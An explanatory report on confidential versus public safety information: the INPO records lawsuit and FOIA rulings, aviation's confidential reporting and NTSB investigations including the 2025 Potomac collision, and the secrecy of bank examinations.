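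The appeals court set that judgment aside in 1987. INPO had said only that it would stop giving the reports to the NRC, not that it would stop writing them or sending them to its members, and the NRC conceded that it had the legal power to demand them. That left the argument about candour, which was that if employees spoke less freely to INPO, the NRC would receive worse reports however it obtained them. The judges sent the case back for evidence on this point.

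In 1990 the trial court ruled for the NRC again, this time mainly because it thought breaking the promise to INPO would make the NRC less efficient and effective. Three appeals judges rejected that reasoning in 1991. They found no basis for thinking that bad feeling between INPO and the NRC would do significant harm, and they sent the case back again for evidence on the quality of the reports, particularly testimony from working-level employees.

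That hearing could have tested the candour argument under oath, which rarely happens. The employees worked for INPO's members and might have repeated their employers' view, but the group's lawyers could have pressed them for examples. The hearing never took place. Two of the three judges had also suggested that the full court reconsider the *National Parks* test, and the government then asked it to.

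### A rule based on the supplier's habits

The full court ruled for the NRC on 21 August 1992, by seven votes to four. The majority kept the *National Parks* test for information that a company must give the government. For information given voluntarily, the D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992) set an easier standard, under which the information is confidential if the company does not normally publish information of that sort.

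The Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) explains why the majority treated voluntary and required submissions differently. A company that submits documents voluntarily can stop, so the government's concern is whether it will keep receiving them. When a company is required to submit documents, the concern is whether they will remain reliable.

The NRC could have forced INPO to hand over the reports, by regulation or subpoena. The majority decided that this did not matter because the NRC had never used the power and because judges should not interfere with an agency's choice of how to get information. *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993), from the Department of Justice, told agencies to apply the easier standard sparingly. It advised that most company information counts as required because an agency can require information informally, for example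 as a condition of bidding for a contract or applying for a licence.

Even so, the rule gave agencies some control over what the public could later read. If a company handed over a safety report at an agency's request, its secrecy depended on the company's own disclosure habits, but a report the agency had ordered the company to produce could stay secret only if someone showed that release would do harm. An agency that had failed to act on a report would therefore be better off if it had requested the report rather than ordered it. There is no sign that the NRC had this in mind, since its agreement with INPO was ten years older than the rule.

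Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, wrote the dissent. According to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a summary in an environmental law journal, the four dissenters thought the majority had departed from precedent and from the Act's main purpose of disclosure. They also objected that the new rule ignored the kind of information involved. This last objection is the most serious for safety findings, because the rule treats a warning about a relief valve the same way as a marketing plan if the supplier usually publishes neither.

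The group's loss became final in 1993, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. After eight years, no court had established that publication would make nuclear workers less candid, and the new rule did not require a court to do so.

### Argus Leader and compelled information

In 2019 the Supreme Court extended much the same protection to information that companies must supply. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps. The lower courts ordered the department to release the figures because publication would not cause the shops substantial competitive harm. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the Supreme Court reversed them and rejected the *National Parks* test's requirement of such harm. It cited one of the appeals judges in the nuclear case, who had written in 1991 that the appeals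 court had made up the test "out of whole cloth".

| Decision | Information supplied voluntarily | Information the supplier must provide |
|---|---|---|
| *National Parks* (1974) | Confidential if release would probably impair the government's access or cause substantial competitive harm | Same test |
| *Critical Mass* (1992) | Confidential if the supplier would not customarily publish it | *National Parks* test |
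| *Argus Leader* (2019) | Confidential at least if the owner keeps it private and the government gave an assurance of privacy | Same test |

The Court left open whether the assurance of privacy is always necessary. Three justices, including Ginsburg, would still have required some genuine harm to the owner's business. Congress had amended the Act in 2016 so that an agency may withhold a record only if it foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects. Judges have disagreed about how much this requirement adds when the record contains company information.

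*Argus Leader* therefore makes it easier for a firm to keep its safety records from the public, even when the law requires it to show them to a regulator. It has less effect on what government inspectors write, because the exemption covers only information that an agency obtains from outside the government. A regulator that wants to publish a firm's records can decline to promise secrecy when it collects them.

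The NRC turned down a request for INPO reports six months after the Supreme Court's decision. A man in Idaho had asked for documents that the reactor supplier GE Hitachi cited in a 2008 filing, so they were at least eleven years old. The NRC asked INPO whether it objected to their release, and INPO said it did, despite their age. The NRC (2019) could not find some of the documents and withheld the rest in full. The man appealed, and the agency upheld its refusal.

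The NRC relied on a sworn statement from INPO that it does not customarily publish such reports and that disclosure would substantially harm its competitive position. The claim of competitive harm seems weak, since INPO is a non-profit to which every American nuclear operator belongs. But the NRC no longer has to convince a judge of that harm if the custom is clear, and the passage of time does not by itself change that custom.

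### Reading without copying

The lawsuit could not have made INPO's plant evaluations public, because the NRC avoids holding copies of them. Under its *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with the NRC, INPO expects utilities to let NRC inspectors read the evaluations at the plant. NRC managers can read them at INPO's offices in Atlanta. GAO found in 1991 that NRC staff were not to take possession of the evaluations, copy them for colleagues or base regulatory action on them.

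The ban on copies also keeps the evaluations outside the Freedom of Information Act. Under the NRC's *Inspection Documents and Records* (2026), which covers company documents in general, a document becomes subject to the Act if an inspector prints it, photocopies it or transcribes it into notes, but not if the inspector only reads it on the company's own network. The NRC therefore needs no exemption to refuse a public request for an evaluation that stays at the plant. A similar restriction applies to the worst-case accident plans of American chemical plants, which people can read in federal reading rooms but not photocopy.

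The event reports are easier for NRC staff to use. INPO sends the finished reports to the agency, which puts them on its internal network and treats them as proprietary.

Until 1990 the NRC largely let each inspector decide whether to read INPO's evaluations. That April a House subcommittee complained that the agency had given the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire a full-power licence without first reviewing certain INPO reports about it. The NRC replied that utilities had to report serious defects anyway. In August, however, it told the senior inspector at every plant to read each evaluation promptly, compare it with the NRC's own results and check that the utility had reported any significant safety issue. Inspectors also had to record that they had read each evaluation. If one raised a concern that could substantially affect safety in the short term, the inspector could, with the agreement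 of the NRC's regional administrator, ask the utility what it was doing about it.

The public record contains what utilities must report by law and what the NRC writes. The NRC must also publish minutes of its coordination meetings with INPO, but these need only list the participants and agenda and briefly summarize the discussion. The 2007 agreement lets the agency publish each plant's radiation exposure figures and INPO's industry-wide performance results. INPO's event analyses and its findings about named plants stay private.

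INPO's findings could in principle become public at a hearing on a utility's application for an operating licence. The hearing board generally considered only the issues that opponents had raised, and the utility had to disclose information relevant to those issues, which could include an INPO evaluation. But opponents who could not read the evaluations had no easy way of knowing which issues to raise, and NRC staff acknowledged that the inspectors who did read them might not know what the board was considering. The staff could not recall a safety issue from an INPO report ever reaching a board this way.

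### What GAO recommended

GAO carried out its 1991 review because two members of Congress feared that the NRC was letting INPO do the NRC's job. GAO found no evidence of this in the NRC's inspections, but it also found hardly any sign that reading INPO's evaluations made a difference. NRC staff said they would use an evaluation in "rare instances" but could not give an example.

GAO recommended that the NRC issue its own notices, even where INPO had already warned the operators privately, but it did not recommend that anyone publish INPO's reports. The public would have learned from the notices that a fault might affect other plants, and nothing an employee had told INPO in confidence would have been exposed.

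GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), the web page that tracks the review, lists the recommendation as implemented, but the 2007 agreement is less firm. GAO had wanted the NRC to disregard INPO's coverage of a problem when deciding whether to issue a notice. Under the agreement, the NRC may not withhold a notice solely because INPO has addressed the problem, but it may count that coverage as one factor.

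### Public-interest groups as a third party

Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, proposed a much stronger watchdog in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They think regulators usually do best by cooperating with firms and holding penalties in reserve. But cooperation requires the two sides to know and trust each other, and a firm can use that closeness to win the regulator over, which academics call capture.

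Their remedy, which they call tripartism, is to bring in a public-interest group as a third party. The group would get all the information available to the regulator, join negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and be able to sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator. It might be a national campaign or, for workplace safety, a trade union.

A hypothetical example shows why this could make capture rarer. Suppose evading a safety rule would save a firm $10 million, and winning over the regulator would cost $6 million in lobbying and favours. Capture is then worth the money. If the firm must also spend $6 million to win over an independent group, the total cost of $12 million exceeds the savings. However, a group with few funds might cost much less to win over than a government agency. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want the position to be contestable, so that a rival group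 can replace one that has become too friendly with the firm.

The Critical Mass Energy Project was the kind of group that tripartism was meant to include. Under tripartism, it would have received the event reports without a lawsuit. It could also have read the plant evaluations, since the NRC has access to them even though it keeps no copies, and it could have gone to court over rule violations that the NRC had not acted on.

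For INPO, though, this would have been close to full publication, because the group opposed nuclear power and had little reason to protect the industry's confidences. INPO had already said in court that it would stop giving its reports to the NRC if the public could get them, and it would presumably have done the same if a campaign group could. The NRC could then have demanded the documents, but it could not have ordered a mechanic to speak frankly to INPO's analysts. A duty of secrecy, with penalties for leaks, would reduce this problem but deprive the group of publicity, its main weapon. The group would still have its seat in negotiations and its right to sue.

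### What a silent reader can do

An organization that can read the reports but not publish them can still press for repairs. It can check whether the firm has done what it promised and, if not, complain to the chief executive or the board. It can also identify weaknesses that several plants share, or tell a legislature how many repairs are overdue without naming the plants. A regulator can also send its own inspectors to examine the equipment and publish what they find.

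The NRC has given up part of this advantage. GAO reported that the agency's staff were not normally to track INPO's findings or the utilities' repairs. Under the 2007 agreement, the NRC steps in to get an INPO finding corrected only if the safety problem is significant and the agency has no other reasonable way to do its job. These limits are stricter than secrecy requires, because an inspector could follow up on a repair without disclosing the evaluation that prompted it.

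INPO can reasonably answer that managers fear fines as well as bad publicity. If the NRC used the evaluations for enforcement, managers might be as guarded with INPO as if the evaluations were public. This objection would not apply to a watchdog that cannot punish, such as a legislature's auditor, which could press for repairs with less risk of making managers less candid.

A watchdog that reads the findings but doesn't act on them may do slightly more harm than good. In the earlier invented example, the watchdog's access lowered the share of faults recorded from 0.80 to 0.75. If firms still fix half of the recorded faults, the safety gain is 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375, compared with 0.40 when only the firm and the regulator read the findings.

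### Watchdogs that nobody listens to

Soon after losing its lawsuit, Public Citizen's Critical Mass Energy Project compared INPO evaluations with the NRC's public reports. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* gives some of the results. The NRC's reports mentioned fewer than half the shortcomings that INPO had identified. INPO listed 35 problems with operator training and qualification, and the NRC addressed 13 of them. NRC inspectors had been able to read all of INPO's findings.

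The NRC's spokesman answered that INPO looks at matters beyond safety and so produces a longer list. The group replied that poorly trained operators may fail to act correctly in an emergency. The figures suggest that the regulator's access had not made much of what INPO knew public, even about training, which is closely tied to safety. The faults may still have been repaired, since INPO follows up its own findings.

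The watchdog would be helped by a right to a written answer by a fixed date and the power to announce when an answer is late or inadequate. Such an announcement would put some public pressure on the firm without describing the fault. GAO does a mild form of this when it posts the status of its recommendations. An announcement can still cause alarm when people know that something is wrong but not what, so a watchdog would have to use the power sparingly.

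Capture is harder to prevent when access depends on the goodwill of the people being inspected, as it sometimes does for outside evaluators at AI developers. The NRC's agreement with INPO is not legally binding, and the institute only "expects" its members to show their evaluations to inspectors. A reader who complains may be shown less next time. A statute could guarantee access, and the watchdog could rotate its staff so that nobody deals with the same firm for too long. Similarly, the NRC's regional staff do not normally observe INPO evaluations at plants in their own region. A second watchdog would also make capture harder, but each additional reader increases the risk of a leak and may make employees more reluctant to speak.

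### Taking the watchdog's word

The public cannot easily tell whether a watchdog that reports no serious problems has found none or has not looked. In the argument over the 35 training problems, for example, the NRC said that INPO's extra findings mostly lay outside its responsibilities, while the group said that many concerned safety. Anyone could have judged who was right by reading the evaluations, but these were secret, and the newspaper could not confirm that the group's copies were genuine.

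One solution is to have an outside body check the watchdog. GAO did this in 1991, when it examined the NRC's files of INPO documents, interviewed both sides and published its conclusions but not the documents. The public had to trust GAO, but GAO answers to Congress and had no part in regulating the plants, so it had less reason than the NRC to report favorably. Such checks would need to happen regularly to deter much, and GAO did this one because two congressmen asked for it.

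Another option is to publish the findings after a delay. If evaluations become public after ten years, a watchdog that ignores a grave fault today knows that outsiders may find out. By then most of the managers will have moved on and the plant will have had time to fix the fault, so the delay should damage candour less than immediate publication would. Some damage would remain, because a lawsuit or a licence renewal can make an old report matter again. American law sets no date for releasing INPO's reports, and INPO could still refuse when the man in Idaho asked for his in 2019.

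## Aviation's confidential reports and public accident investigations

Aviation keeps most reports of mistakes confidential and publishes its investigations of crashes. The confidential reporting system grew out of a crash that a warning might have prevented.

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) flight 514 hit a mountain while descending through cloud, about 25 miles short of Dulles airport, outside Washington. All 92 people on board died. A controller had cleared the crew for the approach while they were 44 miles out, on a route with no clearly defined minimum altitude. The cockpit voice recording shows that the captain noticed a minimum altitude on the chart for the stretch ahead, then reasoned that the clearance let them go lower. They went down to 1,800 feet, which was safe only nearer the airport.

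The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), unclear procedures had led the pilots and controllers to misunderstand each other's responsibilities. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control, had known about the confusing terminology for several years but had not resolved it.

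Six weeks before the crash, a United Airlines crew misunderstood the same clearance on the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to NASA (2021). United learned of the near miss through its anonymous reporting programme and warned its pilots, the NTSB noted in a passage reprinted in US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*. As the candour argument predicts, people admitted a nearly fatal mistake in private, and their employer acted on it. But TWA's pilots needed the warning just as much, and United had no channel for sending it to them.

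### How a report becomes public without its author

The FAA started its own reporting programme in May 1975. Pilots had good reason to be wary of it, since the FAA could fine them or suspend their licences. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the private pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA as recognising that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run the programme with FAA money. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

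Most reports concern small events. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina, who supports a similar system for AI incidents, describes one he filed. Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's instruction to stay out of the busy airspace around an airport. Accascina thought the controller had cleared him to enter, and he flew through a corner of it. The mistake caused no harm, but the same misunderstanding could kill people on another day.

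NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to such a report. Two analysts, usually former pilots, controllers or mechanics, read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard that needs fixing soon, they alert the airport, manufacturer or FAA office responsible, leaving out anything that could identify the reporter. They group reports of the same event and choose some for full analysis, for which they may phone the reporter with questions. Then they remove the identifying details, return the part of the form with the reporter's name on it to the reporter, and destroy the original, so NASA no longer has a name to disclose.

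The returned strip is the reporter's proof of having filed, and it can be worth a good deal. It supports a safe harbour, a promise to spare people who report a fault some or all of the penalties for it. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it may still record it, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the reporter meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
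- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she should have become aware of it.

Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to file. ASRS has offered secrecy and leniency together from the start, so its popularity is weaker evidence that confidentiality encourages reporting than it seems. Nobody knows how many reports would arrive if NASA kept the names secret but the FAA waived no penalties, or the reverse.

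Anyone can search the database of de-identified reports, which goes back to 1988, or read the monthly bulletin, *Callback*. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total at more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts. NASA cannot order recipients to act on an alert, but some do. After a 2023 alert, the airport in Los Angeles agreed to enlarge and move an X painted on a stretch of closed pavement so that pilots would not mistake the pavement for a taxiway.

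Readers of the database can usually tell which airport a report concerns but not which airline. They can learn from the mistake and press an airport to repaint its markings, but they can't use the reports to avoid airlines whose crews keep making errors. The system therefore does little to create the market pressure that the publicity argument relies on.

### Why the number of reports says little about danger

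ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its first years and 8,841 a month by 2023. This roughly 22-fold increase does not mean that flying became 22 times as dangerous. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'* reports that NASA saw the high number as good news. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

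The number of reports depends on how much people fly, how easy the form is to fill in, how many pilots know about the waiver and how much they trust NASA. Two pilots may report the same event, and events that nobody notices go unreported. The reports are good evidence of how things go wrong, since a single account can reveal a confusing chart, but they can't show how often, because the people who file are not a random sample and nobody knows what the others would have reported.

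A survey can do better by choosing pilots at random and asking each one how many hours they have flown and what went wrong, so that it also counts pilots with nothing to report. NASA began such a survey, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service, in 1997. According to GAO, NASA expected the surveys to become permanent and to track the rates of safety events over the years. NASA's contractor interviewed about 24,000 airline and private pilots by telephone, and the project cost $8.5 million. NASA ended it in January 2007 without fully analysing the results.

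### The survey that NASA withheld

The Associated Press spent more than 14 months trying to get the survey results from NASA under the Freedom of Information Act. On 22 October 2007 it reported that NASA had refused to release them. According to SpaceNews's summary of the story, the survey showed that near collisions and bird strikes happened far more often than the government had recognised, and NASA had told its contractor to purge the data from its computers.

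*No Space for Aviation Safety at NASA*, an account by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that NASA's refusal letter gave an unusually frank reason: the data could "materially affect the public confidence in, and the commercial welfare of," airlines and other aviation companies. NASA in effect conceded that publication would have put pressure on the airlines. This differs from the candour argument, since NASA did not claim that passengers' alarm would make pilots less honest.

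AviationPros' *Airline profits not valued more than safety, NASA says* (2007) reports that NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, disowned the wording within days. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Pilot survey on safety*, a NASA official then gave a better reason for withholding the data. NASA had promised the pilots anonymity, and breaking that promise would make future surveys harder. The names of pilots and airlines had been removed, but the official said that a pilot's remarks about a particular flight might still identify the pilot.

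That risk was real, but NASA could have dealt with it by removing the remarks. A rate, such as the number of near collisions per 100,000 flying hours, doesn't identify anyone. The promise of anonymity was also made to the pilots, and it gave the airlines no claim to secrecy.

Griffin told a House committee on 31 October that NASA had mishandled the end of the project, but he also suggested that some conclusions drawn from the raw data were flawed (SpaceNews). He may have been right, since a survey can count one event twice if both pilots of an aircraft describe it. Robert Dodd, a safety consultant, told the same committee that the data were of good quality and that existing systems could not replace the survey because some airlines had no reporting or flight-data programmes (Dodd, 2007). Outside statisticians could have settled the disagreement if they had been able to see the data. At the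 hearing, Griffin agreed to release them by the end of the year (House Committee on Science and Technology, 2007).

### What the airlines share with one another

Many airlines run their own version of ASRS, called an Aviation Safety Action Program. An employee's report goes to a committee representing management, the union and the FAA. If the committee accepts the report, the airline and the FAA can't use it as a basis for discipline, and federal rules protect it from public disclosure. Air traffic controllers have a similar programme. Pilots distrusted the FAA in 1975, but it now helps to review their reports, apparently without discouraging them from reporting. This suggests that a promise not to punish can sometimes substitute for keeping the regulator out, though here the reports are also kept secret from outsiders.

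Airlines also download data from the recorders on their aircraft after ordinary flights. The data show, for example, how often crews received a collision alarm with an instruction to climb or descend. The recorder captures an event whether or not the pilot mentions it, so the data don't depend on candour the way pilots' reports do. Pilots still want a promise that managers will not use the data against them.

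The airlines' reports and recordings go into a restricted pool, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) program. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit contractor, removes identifying details and combines the airlines' data with the FAA's radar tracks and other records. The pool had 42 participants in 2012 and more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. Each can compare its own figures with the combined figures for the rest. If such a pool had existed in 1974, United's warning could have reached TWA, but participants now wait three to six months before the data they submit appear in it.

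The NTSB has only narrow watchdog access to the pool. Under a 2012 memorandum, it may request only information related to specific airline accidents. The pool's executive board must approve each request and anything from the answer that the NTSB wants to publish. The NTSB can therefore use the pool to help explain a crash, but it has no right to search it for signs of future crashes. NRC inspectors have much better access, since they may read INPO's evaluation of a nuclear plant at any time.

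### Accident investigations

After a crash, almost everything becomes public. Jennifer Homendy (2026), who chairs the NTSB, describes its task in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* as establishing the facts and probable cause of every civil aviation accident in the United States. The board is independent of the FAA and publishes its reports, but it can recommend changes, not order them.

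Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an accident investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. It also recommends a final report within twelve months (Wood, 2026, *NTSB Final Report*). In the United States, a federal statute bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages. The exclusion of blame and the US statute both encourage candour, because witnesses can speak more freely to investigators who are not preparing a case against them.

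The NTSB does not assign blame, but its findings can still be harsh. It states outright which organisations failed and how, though it usually refers to individuals by their jobs. In its report on the 2025 collision over Washington, it quotes a controller who felt "a little overwhelmed" ten or fifteen minutes before the crash, without naming him. As with the chilled work environment at Palisades, the authorities published a conclusion about the organisation and shielded the individual who spoke.

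### Fifteen thousand close encounters

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was following a charted route down the river, and the jet was about to land on runway 33. A helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet, over the river's eastern shore, would pass about 75 feet beneath a jet on the normal descent to the runway.

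Six weeks later the NTSB announced that airliners and helicopters had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other there 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of these cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. Michigan Public (2025) reported 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings in the period, so the 15,214 encounters were equal to 1.6% of that total. Many of these encounters were probably not near misses, because a helicopter pilot who can see the jet may legitimately pass close to it.

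The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), also lists the other records of close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport.

| Record | Close calls near the airport | Who could see it before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Radar tracks | 15,214 in 39 months, 85 of them very close | FAA and the managers of the airlines' pool |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 85 from February 2020 to October 2024 | The airline concerned, its review committee and the pool |
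| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 from January 2011 to August 2023 | FAA and the pool |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 from March 2013 to March 2024 | FAA and the pool |
| NASA's ASRS database | 33 from 1988 to 2024 | Anyone |
| FAA's near-collision database | 30 from January 1987 to March 2021 | Anyone, but the FAA stopped adding to it in 2021 |
| Army near-miss reports | None from October 2019 to February 2025 | Army |

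The table shows again that the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of events. Airline pilots filed about 18 reports a year, while radar recorded about 26 very close encounters a year and nearly 4,700 under the looser definition. The Army's reporting tool contained nothing about the area, although military helicopters made 79% of the flights on the local helicopter routes in the 13 months to January 2025. Anyone relying on the public ASRS database would have found about one close call a year.

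The final report shows that the NTSB's figures came from radar, although Homendy said when they were first released that they came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time", according to FlightGlobal. Radar records an encounter whether or not anyone admits to it, so publishing the counts would not have discouraged any pilot from speaking. A monthly total would also have revealed little about sensitive flights, though the Army might have objected to publishing their tracks.

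Hardly anyone was looking at the radar data this way. The FAA's software flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but the staff who reviewed them mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule and classified none of them as a near collision. PSA had no access to the radar counts, and the Army did not belong to the pool. The pool's managers had studied the cockpit alarms that prompt pilots to climb or descend, but on a descending aircraft these alarms stop working below 900 feet, so they missed the stretch of river beside the runway. By that measure, Reagan National looked safer than most airports, with 13.9 alarms per 10,000 flights compared with a national average of 21.7.

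Controllers at the airport had recognised the danger without these figures. After a near collision between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, in the same area as the later crash, they formed a group to study helicopter traffic. The group proposed moving or abolishing that part of the route, and later asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the pilots' chart. The FAA didn't move the route, and members of the group recalled hearing little about why. It declined to mark the danger spots because it used such markings only for ground traffic.

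The controllers' experience is strong evidence for one part of the argument for publicity. The people who knew most about the danger raised it repeatedly inside the FAA, which did not act. The FAA was also in an awkward position because it had drawn the route, ran the tower and regulated safety. An outsider who had read the radar counts and the controllers' proposals could have asked good questions.

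But candour was also a problem. A former quality-control specialist at the tower told the NTSB that controllers often failed to report aircraft that came too close to each other, and that managers discouraged such reports because they made the tower "look bad". She said she suffered retaliation for raising concerns. The tower's manager described its safety culture as robust. If her account is right, knowing that others inside the FAA would read the reports was enough to make managers want fewer of them.

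The NTSB's investigation summary, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, lists the FAA's decisions first in its statement of probable cause. The FAA had placed a helicopter route too close to a runway approach, failed to review the route and the available data regularly, and not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. The board also blamed the air traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, the helicopter crew's failure to do so, the tower team's workload and the Army's failure to warn pilots about altimeter errors. It listed a lack of effective data sharing among the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor.

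The NTSB recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, keep a public database of such encounters, and promptly tell everyone involved in a near collision or a cockpit alarm. It did not ask anyone to publish the pilots' confidential reports. Telling the people involved may achieve a lot on its own. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that they were setting off alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

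It is harder to say whether publishing the counts earlier would have saved the 67 people. The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the crash. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB published the figures and urgently recommended closing that section of the route at certain times, and three days later the FAA removed the section from its charts. But the FAA was responding to the crash as well as the figures, so its actions don't show what it would have done about the figures alone. Before the crash, it could have answered that most of the encounters were legal and that the airport had fewer alarms than average. With no agreed definition of "too close", outsiders would have found it hard to show that Reagan National was worse than other airports.

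Public findings do not guarantee repairs either. Recommendations were still open 18 months after the collision. In *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, issued on 27 July 2026, Homendy (2026) insisted that all 50 were necessary to prevent another such accident.

### What the falling accident rate can show

Airline travel has become far safer since 1974. Before the Washington collision, American passenger airlines had gone almost 16 years without a major fatal crash. This record shows that an industry can keep millions of reports confidential and still become very safe. People in other industries often cite it as proof that confidential reporting works, but it doesn't show how much the reports contributed.

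Werfelman (2024) writes that the crash of TWA 514 led to calls not only for confidential reporting but also for systems that warn pilots of terrain ahead and for changes in how controllers speak to pilots. Terrain warnings would have reduced deaths even if nobody had filed a report. Airlines also got better engines, simulators and collision alarms over the same decades. NASA credits ASRS with a part in several reforms, including the 1981 rule against idle conversation in the cockpit at critical moments, but concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". Researchers also can't use this record to separate the effects of confidentiality from those of publicity, because American aviation, like American nuclear power, had both throughout.

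The years without a major crash also included the 39 months of close encounters at Reagan National. As an illustration, if each of the 85 closest encounters had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a collision, the chance of getting through all of them safely would be 0.999^85, or about 92%. Even at an alarming 1 in 200, it would be about 65%. As with severe reactor accidents, a record without collisions would be likely at either level of risk.

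Close encounters are common enough to track statistically, and radar detects them whether or not anyone is afraid to report them. If the FAA builds the public database that the NTSB wants, researchers could compare airports and check whether encounters become rarer after a route changes. They could also compare the radar counts with the number of confidential reports about the same airports to estimate directly how many encounters pilots and controllers don't report.

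## Bank examinations and the fear of causing a run

A published warning about a bank can make the bank fail by starting a run, or rush of withdrawals, whereas publishing the number of close encounters at an airport can't make two aircraft collide. American regulators give the risk of a run as their main reason for keeping most examination results secret. But they have had to publish their formal orders against banks since 1989, and they have published stress test results for the largest banks by name since 2009. Researchers can therefore compare secrecy with publicity more directly in banking than in nuclear power or aviation.

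### What examiners write and who may read it

Three federal agencies examine most American banks: the Federal Reserve (the central bank, or Fed), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Their examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The rating is called CAMELS after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026) describes the ratings as highly confidential and reports that more than 8,500 institutions, including credit unions, receive them.

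Examiners also give the bank a list of faults to correct, which the Fed calls "matters requiring attention" or, for urgent ones, "matters requiring immediate attention". If the bank doesn't correct them, the regulator can reach an informal agreement with its board. As a last resort, the regulator can issue a formal enforcement order, for example to stop an unsafe practice or raise more capital. A bank that violates an order risks fines and the loss of its deposit insurance. Regulators routinely publish only the formal orders. The Freedom of Information Act has a separate exemption for bank examination records, so regulators can withhold them without the arguments about company information that the NRC used to protect INPO's reports.

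Banks must also keep examination findings secret. According to Mondaq's *FDIC Moves To Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules*, the FDIC's rules cover examination reports, ratings and even a bank's internal documents that discuss them. A bank that wants to show any of these to an outsider generally has to apply in writing and give a good reason. It can't advertise its rating, even a good one. If banks with the top rating could advertise it, customers would assume that banks that didn't had poor ratings, and the weak banks' ratings would in effect be public too.

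### How a true finding can ruin a sound bank

Suppose a bank has $10 million in cash and $90 million in loans, and owes its depositors $90 million. Examiners discover that borrowers will never repay $4 million of the loans. The bank is still sound, because it has $96 million to cover debts of $90 million. But it can't sell loans quickly at full value. Assume buyers in a hurried sale pay 75 cents for each dollar of good loans.

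The examiners publish their finding, and depositors withdraw $28 million, about 31% of deposits. The bank pays the first $10 million in cash and sells $24 million of loans to raise the other $18 million. It now has $62 million in good loans, just enough to cover the $62 million it still owes. If depositors withdraw any more, the bank can't repay everyone who stayed, even though it was sound when the examiners described it. If all the depositors withdraw, the bank can raise only $74.5 million, and the last in the queue get nothing.

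A depositor who leaves a sound bank by mistake loses a little interest, but one who stays while the others leave may lose most of the deposit. A depositor who expects many others to leave therefore has reason to withdraw without waiting to learn more, even after reading the finding and believing that the bank can absorb the loss.

News can create this expectation even when it contains little information about the bank. A New York Fed study of the 2023 bank runs found that investors became much more sensitive to a bank's risks when it appeared in the news, whether or not its balance sheet was riskier than its peers' (summarised in ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Even old news had this effect, apparently because it led investors to focus on the same banks.

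Deposit insurance gives depositors less reason to run. The FDIC guarantees up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so most households can ignore a bad finding, but a business with millions in its account can't. In *Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks*, Martin, Puri and Ufier followed the daily balances of individual accounts at one distressed bank. Uninsured depositors left after bad regulatory news, and government guarantees reduced the outflow. The bank also took in large new deposits during the outflow, so a bad finding need not empty a bank that can still attract them.

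### The law that made orders public

Bank regulators gained the power to issue formal orders in 1966 but kept the orders secret for more than twenty years. In 1985, after some expensive bank failures, the FDIC proposed to publish them. Banks warned that publication could cause runs, and only 57 of the 768 letters the FDIC received supported the plan, which stalled. *Confidentiality in Bank Regulation*, a law review article that opposes the secrecy, reports that the FDIC closed or propped up 896 banks from 1985 to 1989, at an estimated cost of $17 billion. In August 1989 Congress passed a law to deal with the collapse of the savings and loan industry, and one section required regulators to publish every final order and any later change or termination.

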